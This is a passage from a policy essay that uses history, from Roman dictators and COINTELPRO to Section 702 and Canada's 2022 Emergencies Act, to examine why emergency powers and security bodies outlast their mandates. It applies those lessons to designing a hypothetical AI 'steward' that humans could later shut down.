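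Emergency powers can outlast the danger that first justified them. Hungary's pandemic emergency ended on 1 June 2022, but by then the government had cited the war in Ukraine as a reason for the same powers. Checking only whether each declaration matched a real event would not have exposed this continuity, because both the pandemic and the war were real. A limit on the mandate would have had to cover the powers themselves, whatever reason the government gave for them.

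In every case a legislature had some way to refuse, so the lack of a legal exit does not explain why these emergencies lasted. A legal exit is of little use if the government controls the people who must use it or can remove them. Johnson blames constitutions that cover how an emergency starts in more detail than how it ends. He prefers Germany's present constitution, which has several kinds of emergency with separate requirements and lets parliament end them. But Israel and Hungary also had expiry dates, and their legislatures kept voting to extend the emergencies. The Reichstag did refuse, but this failed because the president could dissolve it.

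A higher threshold might have helped in Hungary. The 127 votes in October 2025 were 69 percent of those cast, enough for a two-thirds rule but not for the 80 percent that Ackerman would require for a long emergency. Israel's vote of eight to one would pass his test if it counted only the members who voted. If it counted all 120 members of the Knesset, the government would need 96 votes.

Renewal also had little downside for the people who voted for it, and even a financial penalty did not change this for Hungary's migration emergency. The EU was fining Hungary a million euros a day over its asylum policy, and officials in Brussels and Budapest had discussed whether letting two temporary migration laws lapse might help end the fine, according to Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026). Four days later the government extended the emergency. If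 a lapse would have ended the fine at once, the extension to 31 December will cost Hungary about 115 million euros. But experts doubted that a lapse would be enough to end the fine, so Magyar may have thought he was giving up very little.

The long emergencies in Egypt and Hungary ended when the leaders who had used them had lost power or were about to lose it. This fits the ratchet argument, because the officials who relied on the emergency powers no longer decided whether to keep them. It also suggests that legislators judge a power more strictly when they imagine their opponents using it.

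The second uses made the powers harder to give up, even for people who had opposed them. Magyar inherited price caps and loan relief that would have ended with Orbán's state of danger, and Israeli governments would have to replace every law that depends on the 1948 declaration. A surveillance system built to prevent catastrophes could become as hard to switch off if courts relied on its recordings or hospitals used it to find missing patients. Its overseers would have to weigh the loss of those services as well as whether the danger had passed. Keeping a steward's records and equipment separate from ordinary services would be inefficient, but it would avoid giving people who don't fear a catastrophe a reason to keep the steward running.

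## Security bodies whose tasks grew, and some whose tasks did not

The states of emergency in Egypt, Israel, France and Hungary needed renewing every few months or years, so somebody had to consider whether to continue them. Most security agencies are permanent, so nobody has to make that decision. An AI steward would also be permanent, operating whether or not anyone had declared an emergency.

### The FBI and "subversion"

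In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone limited the Bureau of Investigation, the future FBI, to investigating violations of federal law. He wanted it not to investigate political opinions, because a few years earlier the government had arrested thousands of radicals. His rule lasted little more than a decade. In the mid-1930s President Franklin Roosevelt told the bureau to investigate "subversive activities", including some that broke no law. He had good reason to worry about foreign agents, but neither he nor his successors up to Kennedy defined subversion in their orders. *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of a Senate committee led by Frank Church, reconstructs what followed.

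By the mid-1950s the Supreme Court had made it nearly impossible to prosecute members of the Communist Party for their politics. In 1956 the FBI therefore began to disrupt the party in secret, using methods it had developed against wartime spies. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and falsely labelled members as police informers. The bureau called this COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program. The bureau extended it to the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, white hate groups in 1964, black nationalists in 1967 and the New Left in 1968. Headquarters approved 2,370 actions before the programme ended in 1971, according to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976).

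The range of targets also grew within each programme. Agents working against communists went after civil rights leaders simply for not being anti-communist. When a field office reported that one of Martin Luther King's advisers was not a communist sympathizer, headquarters ordered it to keep investigating because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-communist. The bureau classed King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference as a black nationalist "hate group", although it was committed to nonviolence. Nobody at the bureau could define the New Left, another target, except as "more or less an attitude".

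FBI officials told the committee that they had been trying to prevent violence. They reasoned that a smaller group would commit less violence, which justified discouraging people from joining even if neither they nor the group had been violent. This reasoning has no obvious stopping point, since almost anyone might become violent later. The bureau considered King dangerous partly because he might one day abandon nonviolence. A former White House aide who had coordinated a plan for more domestic spying described the risk of moving from the "kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and then to the kid with the wrong bumper sticker.

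Hardly anyone outside the FBI authorized any of this. The bureau gave some attorneys general, and in 1958 the cabinet, vague accounts of the programme against communists and treated their silence as permission. One former attorney general testified that he was too busy to know what the bureau was doing. Another said it would have been politically impossible for him to stop it. The FBI ended COINTELPRO only when it feared exposure, after burglars stole files from one of its Pennsylvania offices and sent them to newspapers.

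Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI opened more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives, but after 1957 nobody was prosecuted under the laws that were meant to justify them. Prosecutions may not reflect successful prevention, so a fairer test is how often investigations gave the bureau advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. A study of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations in 1974 found that only about 2 percent, or some 350, did. The Senate's Church Committee accepted that narrower investigations had caught foreign agents and prevented serious violence.

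A written ban did not protect Americans from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) either. The 1947 law that created it denied it any "internal security functions". But Presidents Johnson and Nixon pressed it to look for foreign influence on the peace movement, a task that sounded like foreign intelligence. The Church Committee reported that the agency indexed the names of 300,000 people in the process.

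### Everyone's telephone records

Congress responded to these scandals with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which required the agencies to get a special court's approval before wiretapping for intelligence purposes. This was a serious reform, but the court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting telephone records in bulk after September 2001, with President Bush's permission but without asking the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In 2006 the government moved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted that all the telephone records were relevant because analysts could not know in advance which ones they would need. The official purpose was still counterterrorism, but the power now covered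 almost everyone with a phone.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the phone records the NSA collected in bulk had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The records had helped identify one unknown suspect, a taxi driver in San Diego who had sent money to a Somali armed group, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never authorized the programme. A month later Congress ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies, where the NSA could query them with court approval.

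The smaller version did not last either. The companies sent the NSA records it had no right to receive, so the agency deleted three years' worth in 2018 and soon gave up the programme. Section 215 itself lapsed in March 2020 because Congress and President Trump could not agree on terms, though the FBI could still use it for investigations already under way. As with Singapore's contact-tracing data, a power that had produced very little was fairly easy to give up. But the public learned of this power only through a 2013 leak, after the special court had been approving its use for seven years.

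### Section 702 and its lapse

The agencies get much more from Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. It lets them collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The special court approves the general procedures once a year. The law grew out of a secret wiretapping programme aimed at al-Qaeda. The court now allows collection on terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade, according to Mondaq's *Congress again approaches deadline for extending FISA 702 authorities*. Congress added drug trafficking to the law's definition of foreign intelligence in 2024, so at least that expansion was public. The number of targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to an estimated 349,823 in 2025.

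The more disputed expansion concerns Americans, whose messages are in the collection because foreigners write to them. The FBI can search the collection for a particular American without a warrant, and did so 119,383 times in 2022. After Congress put stricter approval rules into law in 2024, the number fell to 5,518 that year and rose to 7,413 in 2025, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports. In a letter that appears in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, more than two dozen advocacy groups say that the government has abused the power by spying on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

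The drop in searches may be smaller than it looks, because any searches that left no record could not have been counted. In March 2026 the special court reportedly objected to software filters that let analysts access Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. The government has not published the ruling, and two senators complained in October that it had missed the legal deadline to publish it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

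Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The day before, the House of Representatives had rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, largely because Democrats distrusted the mortgage regulator whom Trump had made acting director of national intelligence. That distrust influenced their votes more than their views of the power itself or the danger it was meant to address.

The lapse has changed little so far. Court orders already in force remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and the court had approved another year of surveillance in March. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the new director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the amount collected had not fallen substantially. If Congress does not act before 17 March 2027, the agencies will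 generally need a separate order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Few people in Congress want to end Section 702. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the new Congress met. Senator Ron Wyden, who has held up past renewals, wants major reforms first, and privacy advocates want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). That suggests the power is useful, though the figure measures how often analysts use the material, not how many attacks it has prevented. This reliance also helps explain why most of the argument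 is about limiting the power and very little is about ending it.

### British councils and the school run

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 governed covert surveillance by many public bodies, including the intelligence services, the police and local councils. Ministers defended it by citing terrorism and serious crime, but it also let councils watch people secretly to detect minor offences. In 2008 officials from Poole council followed a couple and their three children for about three weeks because they suspected the parents of lying about their address to get a child into a popular school. The family had told the truth, and in 2010 a tribunal ruled the surveillance unlawful. Other councils used the act to investigate dog fouling and littering.

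This was only partly mission creep. Some councils had been watching people before 2000, and the act gave them rules. Parliament had also agreed to the wording, even if most people had not noticed how broad it was. From 2012 councils needed a magistrate's approval, and they could generally use covert surveillance only for offences that carried at least six months in prison. Their use of it fell sharply. Fixing the law was relatively easy because the families were ordinary voters, the newspapers found the cases absurd, and no council depended on the power for its existence.

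### What counts as a threat to the peace

The UN Security Council has the broadest mandate of these bodies. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it decides whether there is a "threat to the peace", and it can then impose sanctions or authorize force. In 1945 the drafters were thinking mainly of wars between states. The Charter does not define the phrase, and the Council has applied it to more and more situations:

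- in 1966, white minority rule in Rhodesia
- in 1992, the famine and civil war in Somalia
- in 1994, the military government that had overthrown Haiti's elected president
- in 2001, international terrorism in general
- in 2014, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa

In a 2001 resolution with no end date, the Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Its earlier measures had usually dealt with one country or conflict, but here it was in effect legislating for all states.

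Nobody amended the Charter to allow any of this. Each step needed only nine votes from the fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent ones. No court routinely reviews what the Council calls a threat, as Schmitt's theory would predict. Yet the Council's role has not grown steadily. It did little of this during the Cold War, when the permanent members blocked one another, and in 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have treated climate change as a security risk. Division among the members has limited the Council much more than the words of Article 39 have. It has also kept the Council from acting in wars that plainly fall within its original task.

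### Bodies that stayed narrow or closed

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stayed much closer to its original purpose. It began work in 1997 under a treaty that requires its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. Its inspectors watched the destruction and recorded the amounts destroyed. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks, which had totaled more than 72,000 tonnes worldwide. The inspectors cannot arrest anyone or seize anything. They report to the member states, which also fund the organization.

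The OPCW's task has still grown once in an important way. At first it could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria but could not name the culprit. A separate UN investigation did that until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The next year the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let it identify those responsible. This expansion was made openly and stayed close to the original purpose. The organization also stayed open after 2023, since factories that make ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons. It now describes its main task as preventing the return of chemical weapons, which, unlike destroying stockpiles, has no end point.

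The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox came closer to finishing. The organization intensified it in 1967, when the disease infected more than ten million people a year. In parts of South Asia, vaccinators backed by local officials forced people to accept the vaccine. The last naturally acquired case appeared in Somalia in October 1977. Investigators then searched for hidden cases for two years, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated. Countries stopped vaccinating and the campaign closed, though some of its staff and methods passed to a wider immunization programme. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold the virus decades after scientists first proposed to destroy it.

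The United States also closed powerful agencies at the end of the Second World War. The Office of Censorship had employed more than 10,000 people at its height, most of them reading international mail. It lifted its press code the day after Japan's surrender became known and shut down within three months. The War Production Board, which had decided what factories could make, closed in November 1945. The Office of Strategic Services, the wartime spy agency, is a more doubtful example. President Truman abolished it, but its secret intelligence branch moved to the War Department, and many of its officers later joined the CIA.

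The March of Dimes had a clear task and completed it, but did not close. Roosevelt, who had survived polio, founded the charity in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. It paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which researchers declared safe and effective in 1955. The charity then had thousands of local chapters and many volunteers but little of its original task left, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects. It is a standard example of what sociologists call *goal succession*, and it shows that an organization can outlive its task even without a secret budget or frightened legislators to protect it.

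### Comparing the cases

| Body | Could outsiders see that the task was done? | Who could cut off money or access? | Could it compel people? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI domestic intelligence | No | Congress, which seldom asked | Yes | Grew until exposed |
| NSA telephone records | No | Congress and the courts, once the facts were public | It could compel companies | Grew, then ended |
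| Security Council | No | Member states, especially the permanent five | Yes, through its members | Grew unevenly |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate | Yes, for declared stocks | Member states | No | Grew slightly, continues |
| Smallpox campaign | Yes | Governments | Only through governments | Ended |
| US wartime agencies | Yes | The president and Congress | Yes | Closed, but some work moved elsewhere |
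| March of Dimes | Yes | Donors | No | Found a new cause |

Like the long emergencies, these cases cannot show how common each outcome is, but they count against the idea that bodies close because they lack coercive power. The wartime agencies could censor mail and control factories, yet they closed within months of the war's end, while the March of Dimes carried on without the power to compel anyone. Coercive power matters more for how much harm an expansion does. Donors who disapproved when the charity took up birth defects could stop giving, but King could not opt out of FBI surveillance.

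A countable task seems to help most when someone outside the body controls what happens once the task is done. Governments had no reason to keep paying for smallpox vaccination once the disease was gone, whereas the charity's own leaders chose its new cause and donors supported it. Money and access limited the secret programmes much less. Congress funded the FBI throughout COINTELPRO, but most members did not know they were funding it.

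An AI steward would resemble the FBI more than the smallpox campaign. A year without incidents would not show that its task was done, just as days without killings did not in El Salvador. Its work would be preventive, so it would face the same temptation to move from watching people with weapons to watching people who might want them. Like the FBI, it would have enforcement powers and secret evidence. It could not depend on people agreeing to be watched, because those who refused would include the ones it was built to find.

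Its makers could copy the chemical weapons inspectorate by dividing the mandate into tasks that outsiders can check, such as accounting for every machine that makes DNA, and by having the system report to governments that decide what to do. This would probably keep it narrower but also make it less able to prevent an attack. The inspectorate had this problem in Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries removed and destroyed. In April 2017 Syria's air force killed dozens of people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The inspectors depended on the government's declarations and cooperation, and had been unable to establish that it had given everything up.

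## Emergency powers that were given up

The president and Congress closed America's wartime agencies. In other cases, the people who held emergency powers gave them up themselves, some by choice and others because they were about to lose them anyway. Telling these apart requires knowing whether the holder could have kept the power, what the consequences would have been, and what the holder could expect after giving it up.

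### The Roman dictators

The Roman Republic normally had two consuls, who held office for a year. In a crisis the Senate could advise them to appoint a dictator, and one of them would choose someone other than himself. The dictator received a specific task, such as fighting a war or putting down a revolt. He served for six months or until he had finished the task, whichever came first. (Schmitt based his idea of commissarial dictatorship on this office.)

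Devereaux (2022), in *The Roman Dictatorship*, counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, held by roughly 70 men. None of them seized control of the state. Devereaux argues that they lacked the means, because the other magistrates stayed in office and could refuse to cooperate with a dictator who overstayed his term. A dictator also needed an assembly's vote to pass a law, and he had no authority over the tribunes, officials who protected the common people. To seize power, he would have needed his citizen soldiers to help abolish their own votes, and his six-month term was too short to win that kind of loyalty. He therefore gained little by serving his full term, and leaving early could improve his reputation.

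This record is weaker evidence of self-restraint than the number alone makes it seem. Some dictators had only a minor task, such as holding an election while the consuls were away or hammering a ritual nail into the temple of Jupiter, which gave them little opportunity for a coup. The accounts of the earliest dictators are also unreliable. The most famous early dictator is Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus, whom messengers supposedly found ploughing his farm in 458 BC. He rescued a trapped Roman army, resigned after fifteen days and went back to his plough. Livy, the main source, wrote this more than four centuries later, and historians regard parts of it as legend. Devereaux points out that only the speed of the resignation was unusual, since dictators regularly gave up their power.

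Manius Valerius became dictator in 494 BC to fight a war, while many poorer citizens were in revolt. After winning the war, he urged the Senate to compromise with them, but it refused. According to Livy, he said he could not use his powers to settle an internal dispute, and he resigned early. The story may be partly legend, but it shows that Romans admired a dictator for keeping to his task as well as for leaving on time.

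### Sulla and Caesar

The Romans then appointed no dictators for about 120 years. Devereaux thinks they no longer needed any, because their wars were now far away and they could send a regular commander with a larger army. But these commanders kept their armies for years at a time. When Lucius Cornelius Sulla captured Rome in 82 BC, many of his soldiers had served under him for more than five years and would have faced punishment if he lost.

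Sulla called the Senate together where it could hear his men killing thousands of prisoners. An assembly then passed a law that made him dictator with the task of reforming the constitution. He could make laws by himself, the tribunes could not stop him, and his term had no end date. Devereaux considers this a new office that reused the title of dictator.

Sulla had resigned the dictatorship by 79 BC without being forced to. He had finished his reforms, which strengthened the Senate and weakened the tribunes, so he left behind a constitution of his own design instead of restoring the earlier order. He could retire safely because he had eliminated most of his leading enemies through mass murder and given land in Italy to tens of thousands of his veterans.

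Rome soon repealed important parts of Sulla's reforms, but it could not undo the precedent he had set. Julius Caesar had commanded an army in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC, and his opponents wanted him to give up his command. Many historians think he feared prosecution if he returned to Rome as a private citizen, though others doubt the threat was serious. He invaded Italy instead, and in 49 BC he became dictator through a special law like Sulla's. He received the office repeatedly, and in February 44 BC he took it for life. Some of his supporters had probably hoped he would eventually resign, as Sulla had. A group of senators killed him in March.

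The Roman biographer Suetonius quotes an enemy of Caesar who claimed to have heard Caesar say that Sulla did not know his political ABC when he resigned the dictatorship. Whether or not Caesar said this, he had good reason to think resigning would be more dangerous for him than it had been for Sulla. He had pardoned many of his opponents, including Brutus and Cassius, who later led the plot to kill him. Sulla also wanted the Senate to govern after he left, whereas Caesar seems to have had no plan for a Rome without himself in charge.

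A strict six-month limit on dictators would not have stopped Sulla or Caesar, because both had marched on Rome with an army before becoming dictator. The old limits worked while every military command was short. Once generals could keep their armies for years, the rules about dictators no longer covered the most dangerous power in the state.

### Washington

In June 1775 the Continental Congress gave George Washington command of the army fighting Britain. In December 1776, with the British close to Philadelphia, Congress gave him the power for six months to raise more troops, seize supplies and arrest people who refused its paper money. He replied that the sword should be "the first thing laid aside" once the country's liberties were secure. On 23 December 1783, about a month after the last British troops left New York, he went before Congress and resigned.

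Washington's best chance to take power had come in March 1783 at Newburgh, New York. Congress had not paid the army, and an anonymous letter urged the officers to defy Congress until they were paid. Washington talked them out of it. If he had led them instead, Congress would have had no other army to stop him.

Washington might have found it hard to rule, however. He would have had to raise the money that Congress lacked and control thirteen states that had their own militias, and by December most of his soldiers had gone home. He also had a comfortable alternative, because he owned a large estate in Virginia, worked by enslaved people, and was the most admired man in the country, which elected him its first president six years later. His resignation was the freest choice described here except Sulla's, but he gave up much less than a man who could have kept a crown would have.

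Washington knew the story of Cincinnatus, and in 1783 he became the first president of a society of officers named after him. A legend is poor evidence of what happened in 458 BC, but it can still influence people who want to be admired as Cincinnatus was.

### Britain after 1945

Britain gave up some of its wartime powers quickly. The government ended detention without trial in May 1945, as the war in Europe ended. Parliament had postponed general elections throughout the war, but Britain held one that July, while it was still fighting Japan. Winston Churchill's party lost heavily, and he resigned as prime minister the day the results came in.

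The economic controls lasted much longer. The new Labour government passed a law to keep many of them for up to five years. In 1946 it rationed bread, which the wartime government had never done, and the last food rationing did not end until 1954. Ratchet theorists would expect detention without trial to last longer than rationing, since it affected only a few people while rationing burdened everyone. Rationing most likely lasted longer because it was still needed after the war, when Britain was short of food and of the dollars to buy it.

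Identity cards are harder to explain in this way. Parliament introduced them in 1939 as an emergency measure, after a register in the First World War had failed. Agar, in *Identity cards in Britain*, argues that officials learned from that failure and gave the second register a "parasitic vitality" by tying it to food rationing, so people had to keep their registration up to date to get their rations. By 1950 the register had 39 functions, according to openDemocracy. The Adam Smith Institute's *The abolition of Identity Cards* lists military service, family allowances and the new health service among Labour's reasons for keeping the cards. Aneurin Bevan, the minister who founded the health service, called them "repugnant" but said that the country needed them while many military deserters were still at large, according to the Liberal Democrat History Group's *Harry Willcock* (2014).

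In December 1950 a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock for speeding in London and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused to produce it, and argued in court that the emergency behind the law was over. The magistrates convicted him but did not punish him. Roberts (1992), who attended the appeal as a law student, recalled in *Identifiable problems* that seven judges heard it in June 1951, an unusually large number. Willcock lost because, although the war had ended, the government had never issued the formal order that would have ended the act, as the case summary *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle* explains. The government could therefore keep the act in force six years after the war by not issuing that order.

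The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, nevertheless criticized the police, saying that using wartime laws in peacetime tended to turn "law-abiding citizens into lawbreakers", as The Independent later reported. London's police commissioner then told officers to demand identity cards only when absolutely necessary, for example from a suspected deserter, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1951 vol 489 cc193-4W* (1951).

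The Conservatives won the election that October after promising to "set the people free", and four months later they ended the requirement to carry a card. The health service kept using the registration numbers, according to the minister's statement in Hansard's *HC Deb 21 February 1952 vol 496 cc414-7* (1952). Labour could have ended the requirement at any time but would have had to replace the cards in dozens of everyday tasks. The Conservatives had to do this too, but they had promised to remove controls and had no need to defend Labour's decision to keep the cards. As in Hungary, the holders of the power had to lose an election first, but the Conservatives had a strong political reason to abolish what they inherited, which Hungary's new government lacked.

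### India in 1977

In June 1975 an Indian court cancelled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament because government officials had helped her campaign. Within two weeks her government declared an emergency. It jailed more than 100,000 people without trial, censored the press and carried out a sterilization campaign that often relied on force. Parliament twice postponed the election due in 1976, while many of its opposition members were in prison.

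In January 1977 Gandhi unexpectedly called an election for March and released most of the opposition leaders. Her party won 154 seats, down from about 350, and she lost her own seat. Her government ended the emergency on 21 March, and she resigned the next day.

Historians disagree about why Indira Gandhi called the 1977 election. She may have wanted to restore her reputation as a democrat, at home or abroad. Some accounts say that intelligence reports had told her she would win, and censorship made it hard for her to learn otherwise. If she expected to win, she chose to give up power when she accepted defeat, not when she called the election.

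After Indira Gandhi lost the March 1977 election, she had much less choice about giving up power. To stay, she would have needed the army and civil service to help her cancel the result, and the army had shown no interest in politics. Leaving was also risky, because the winners included people she had imprisoned. The new government arrested her that October, though a magistrate freed her the next day, and parliament jailed her for a week in December 1978. But voters could also return her to office, and they did in January 1980.

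India had been under another emergency the whole time. The government had declared it in December 1971 because of a two-week war with Pakistan, and it stayed in force for more than five years. Gandhi's successors revoked it within days of taking office.

### Canada in 2022

In early 2022 protesters against COVID-19 rules filled central Ottawa with lorries and blocked several border crossings. On 14 February Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency, the first use of the Emergencies Act of 1988. The police could ban people from protest areas, and banks had to freeze the accounts of certain protesters without a court order. The powers would expire after 30 days unless parliament extended them, according to The Conversation's *Emergencies Act revoked after 10 days of police clampdowns helped end blockades* (2022).

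Trudeau revoked the emergency after nine days. According to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2022), the government's reason was that the police had cleared Ottawa and the crossings and could deal with any new blockade under ordinary law. This is plausible, but he was also at risk of losing the powers. The House of Commons had approved the emergency by 185 votes to 151, with the help of a smaller party, the New Democrats. CTV News' *House of Commons passes Emergencies Act motion after fractious debate* reported that their leader had said they would withdraw their support once the measures were unnecessary. The Senate had not yet voted. Under the Department of Justice Canada's *Emergencies Act*, a vote against the emergency in either house would have ended it that day.

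David Wells, a Conservative senator, claimed that the government "saw the writing on the wall". Pierre Dalphond, a Trudeau appointee, had decided to vote against the emergency because no judge oversaw the freezing of accounts. Both statements appear in Legal Insurrection's *Canadian Senator* (2022), a post on a partisan blog, and two senators are not enough to show that the government would have lost the Senate vote. The vote was also not imminent. In *Emergency orders lifted before the Senate votes were cast*, the journalist Smith (2022) wrote that senators were in their second full day of speeches with no end in sight.

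In the Senate of Canada's *Senate Debates* (2022), Senator Terry Mercer argued for keeping the emergency powers because protesters were still camping outside Ottawa. "Are we certain it's over?" he asked. Less than half an hour later, the government's representative announced that the emergency had ended. Mercer had made the usual argument for keeping an emergency power, and the government could have used it to keep the powers for another three weeks if parliament had agreed.

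Trudeau lost very little by giving up the powers. The police had already cleared the streets, he avoided a possible defeat, and he remained prime minister for three more years. But he did not give up everything. The emergency order had required crowdfunding platforms to report to Canada's financial intelligence agency, and in April 2022 the government made this requirement permanent through ordinary regulations. The change was small and arguably sensible, but it still normalized an emergency measure.

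The act also required an inquiry, and in 2023 the Public Order Emergency Commission, led by Judge Paul Rouleau, concluded that the government had met the "very high threshold" for an emergency. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld its ruling. The appeal judges found that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a national emergency as the act defines it, or that existing laws were inadequate. They also found that the measures had violated freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable searches. The government has appealed again, and written arguments in the Supreme Court of Canada are scheduled to continue until May 2027 (*Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, 2026). If the lower courts are right, the government was never entitled to the power that it promptly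 gave up.

### Conditions for letting go

Most of these holders could expect a tolerable life after giving up their powers. Early Roman dictators and Washington could expect honour, and Churchill and Gandhi could run for office again. To keep their powers, most would also have needed help from people who might have refused it, such as other magistrates, soldiers or members of parliament. In some cases everyone could see that the task was finished, because a Roman army had won its war, the British had left New York, or the lorries had left Ottawa.

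None of these conditions was necessary in every case. Nobody could refuse Sulla, and no event marked the end of Gandhi's emergency. A visible end is not enough either. Everyone in Britain knew the war was over, yet the identity cards lasted almost seven more years.

Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines also called an early election that he expected to win, but he did not give up power willingly. He declared martial law in September 1972, fifteen months before the constitution would have required him to leave office. In January 1981 he formally ended martial law but kept the power to rule by decree. He later called the early election for February 1986. Independent observers reported widespread fraud, but the legislature, which his party controlled, declared him the winner. He left only after part of the army rebelled and huge crowds protected the rebels.

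Gandhi's opponents could count on officials to announce that she had lost. Marcos controlled the body that declared the winner, so he could claim that voters had re-elected him. He also had more to fear from leaving, because many people accused him of stealing vast sums of public money and suspected his government of murdering his main rival, Benigno Aquino. These differences fit the conditions, but Marcos had been in power for twenty years and Gandhi's emergency had lasted less than two, so one comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

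If fear of punishment makes people hold on to power, that is a problem for designs like Gross's, in which officials who break the law must face the public's judgement. Officials who have done something terrible have a reason to prevent that judgement. A promise of immunity would make it easier for them to give up power, but it would also remove a reason to behave well. Canada's compulsory inquiry is a compromise that exposes what the government did without itself punishing anyone. Eyre, who supports the challengers in court, concedes in *Trudeau's ultimate overreach* that none of those responsible will go to jail.

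The people who run an AI steward could face the same choice. If the steward had killed or imprisoned innocent people by mistake, shutting it down might give investigators access to its records, so its operators would have a personal reason to say that the danger continued. One remedy would be to punish operators much more severely for obstructing a shutdown than for honest mistakes made while the steward was running. Another would be to give investigators access to the records from the start, so that keeping the steward running would not hide anything.

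Famous examples of people giving up power are a poor guide to how often it happens, because they became famous for being surprising. George III reportedly said that Washington would be the greatest man in the world if he returned to his farm. The story is second-hand, but the remark makes sense only if people expected a victorious general to keep power. Few people have heard of the Roman dictators who held an election and then stepped down, although they outnumbered dictators like Sulla and Caesar. A list of well-known cases can therefore make giving up power look rarer and more dependent on good character than it was in Rome, where the office gave even an ambitious man little reason to stay.

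## Which legal limits have held

The six-month limit on Roman dictators held for three centuries because other magistrates could refuse to cooperate with a man who overstayed his term. Modern limits include expiry dates, votes to end an emergency, court review, and rules that legislators wrote before the emergency. Each has worked in some places and failed in others, depending largely on who had to enforce it.

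### Expiry dates

Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act on 29 November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The act let ministers ban organizations and bar suspects from Great Britain, and it let the police hold people for up to seven days without bringing them before a judge. It was due to expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed or re-enacted it until 2000, then passed a permanent law instead, although the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 had largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland.

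The government never lost a renewal vote. For more than a decade the Labour opposition voted against renewal, and the Conservatives accused it of being soft on terrorism. Ratchet theorists expect this kind of blame to keep a power alive. But the votes had some effect. In 1998 a Labour government dropped the power to bar people from Great Britain by leaving it out of that year's renewal. The permanent law also added one limit, requiring the police to get a judge's approval to hold a suspect for more than 48 hours.

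In the United States, 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and set new expiry dates for the other two, which finally lapsed in 2020. One of those two was Section 215, the legal basis for collecting telephone records in bulk.

Nobody seems to have counted, across many countries, how often expiry dates end emergency powers. The closest substitute is the record of the US National Emergencies Act, under which an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. By February 2026 presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the act, and more than half were still in effect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court put the brakes on Trump* (2026). The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists the declarations and their renewals, and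 only a handful appear to have lapsed without renewal. Two of those lapses made little difference because another emergency already covered the same country or property.

Presidents also renew emergencies whose original purpose has gone. In 2014 President Obama ended the protection of a development fund for Iraq, the reason for an emergency declared in 2003, but he left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026. By the Brennan Center's reckoning, one of the emergencies over Iran lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. The sanctions continued anyway. (The government could reply that the act counts from the anniversary of the declaration, which would make the renewal punctual.)

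This record is evidence against relying on expiry dates that the holder of a power can extend alone by publishing an annual notice. It is weaker evidence against expiry dates that only a legislature can extend, though a loyal majority can make those votes a formality too.

### Votes to end an emergency

Congress meant the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to make emergencies easy to end. According to Becky Little on the History Channel's website, a Senate committee formed in 1973 had found four still in force: Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 banking emergency, one declared by Truman and two by Nixon. The act ended all four and allowed a simple majority in each house to end any future emergency without the president's signature.

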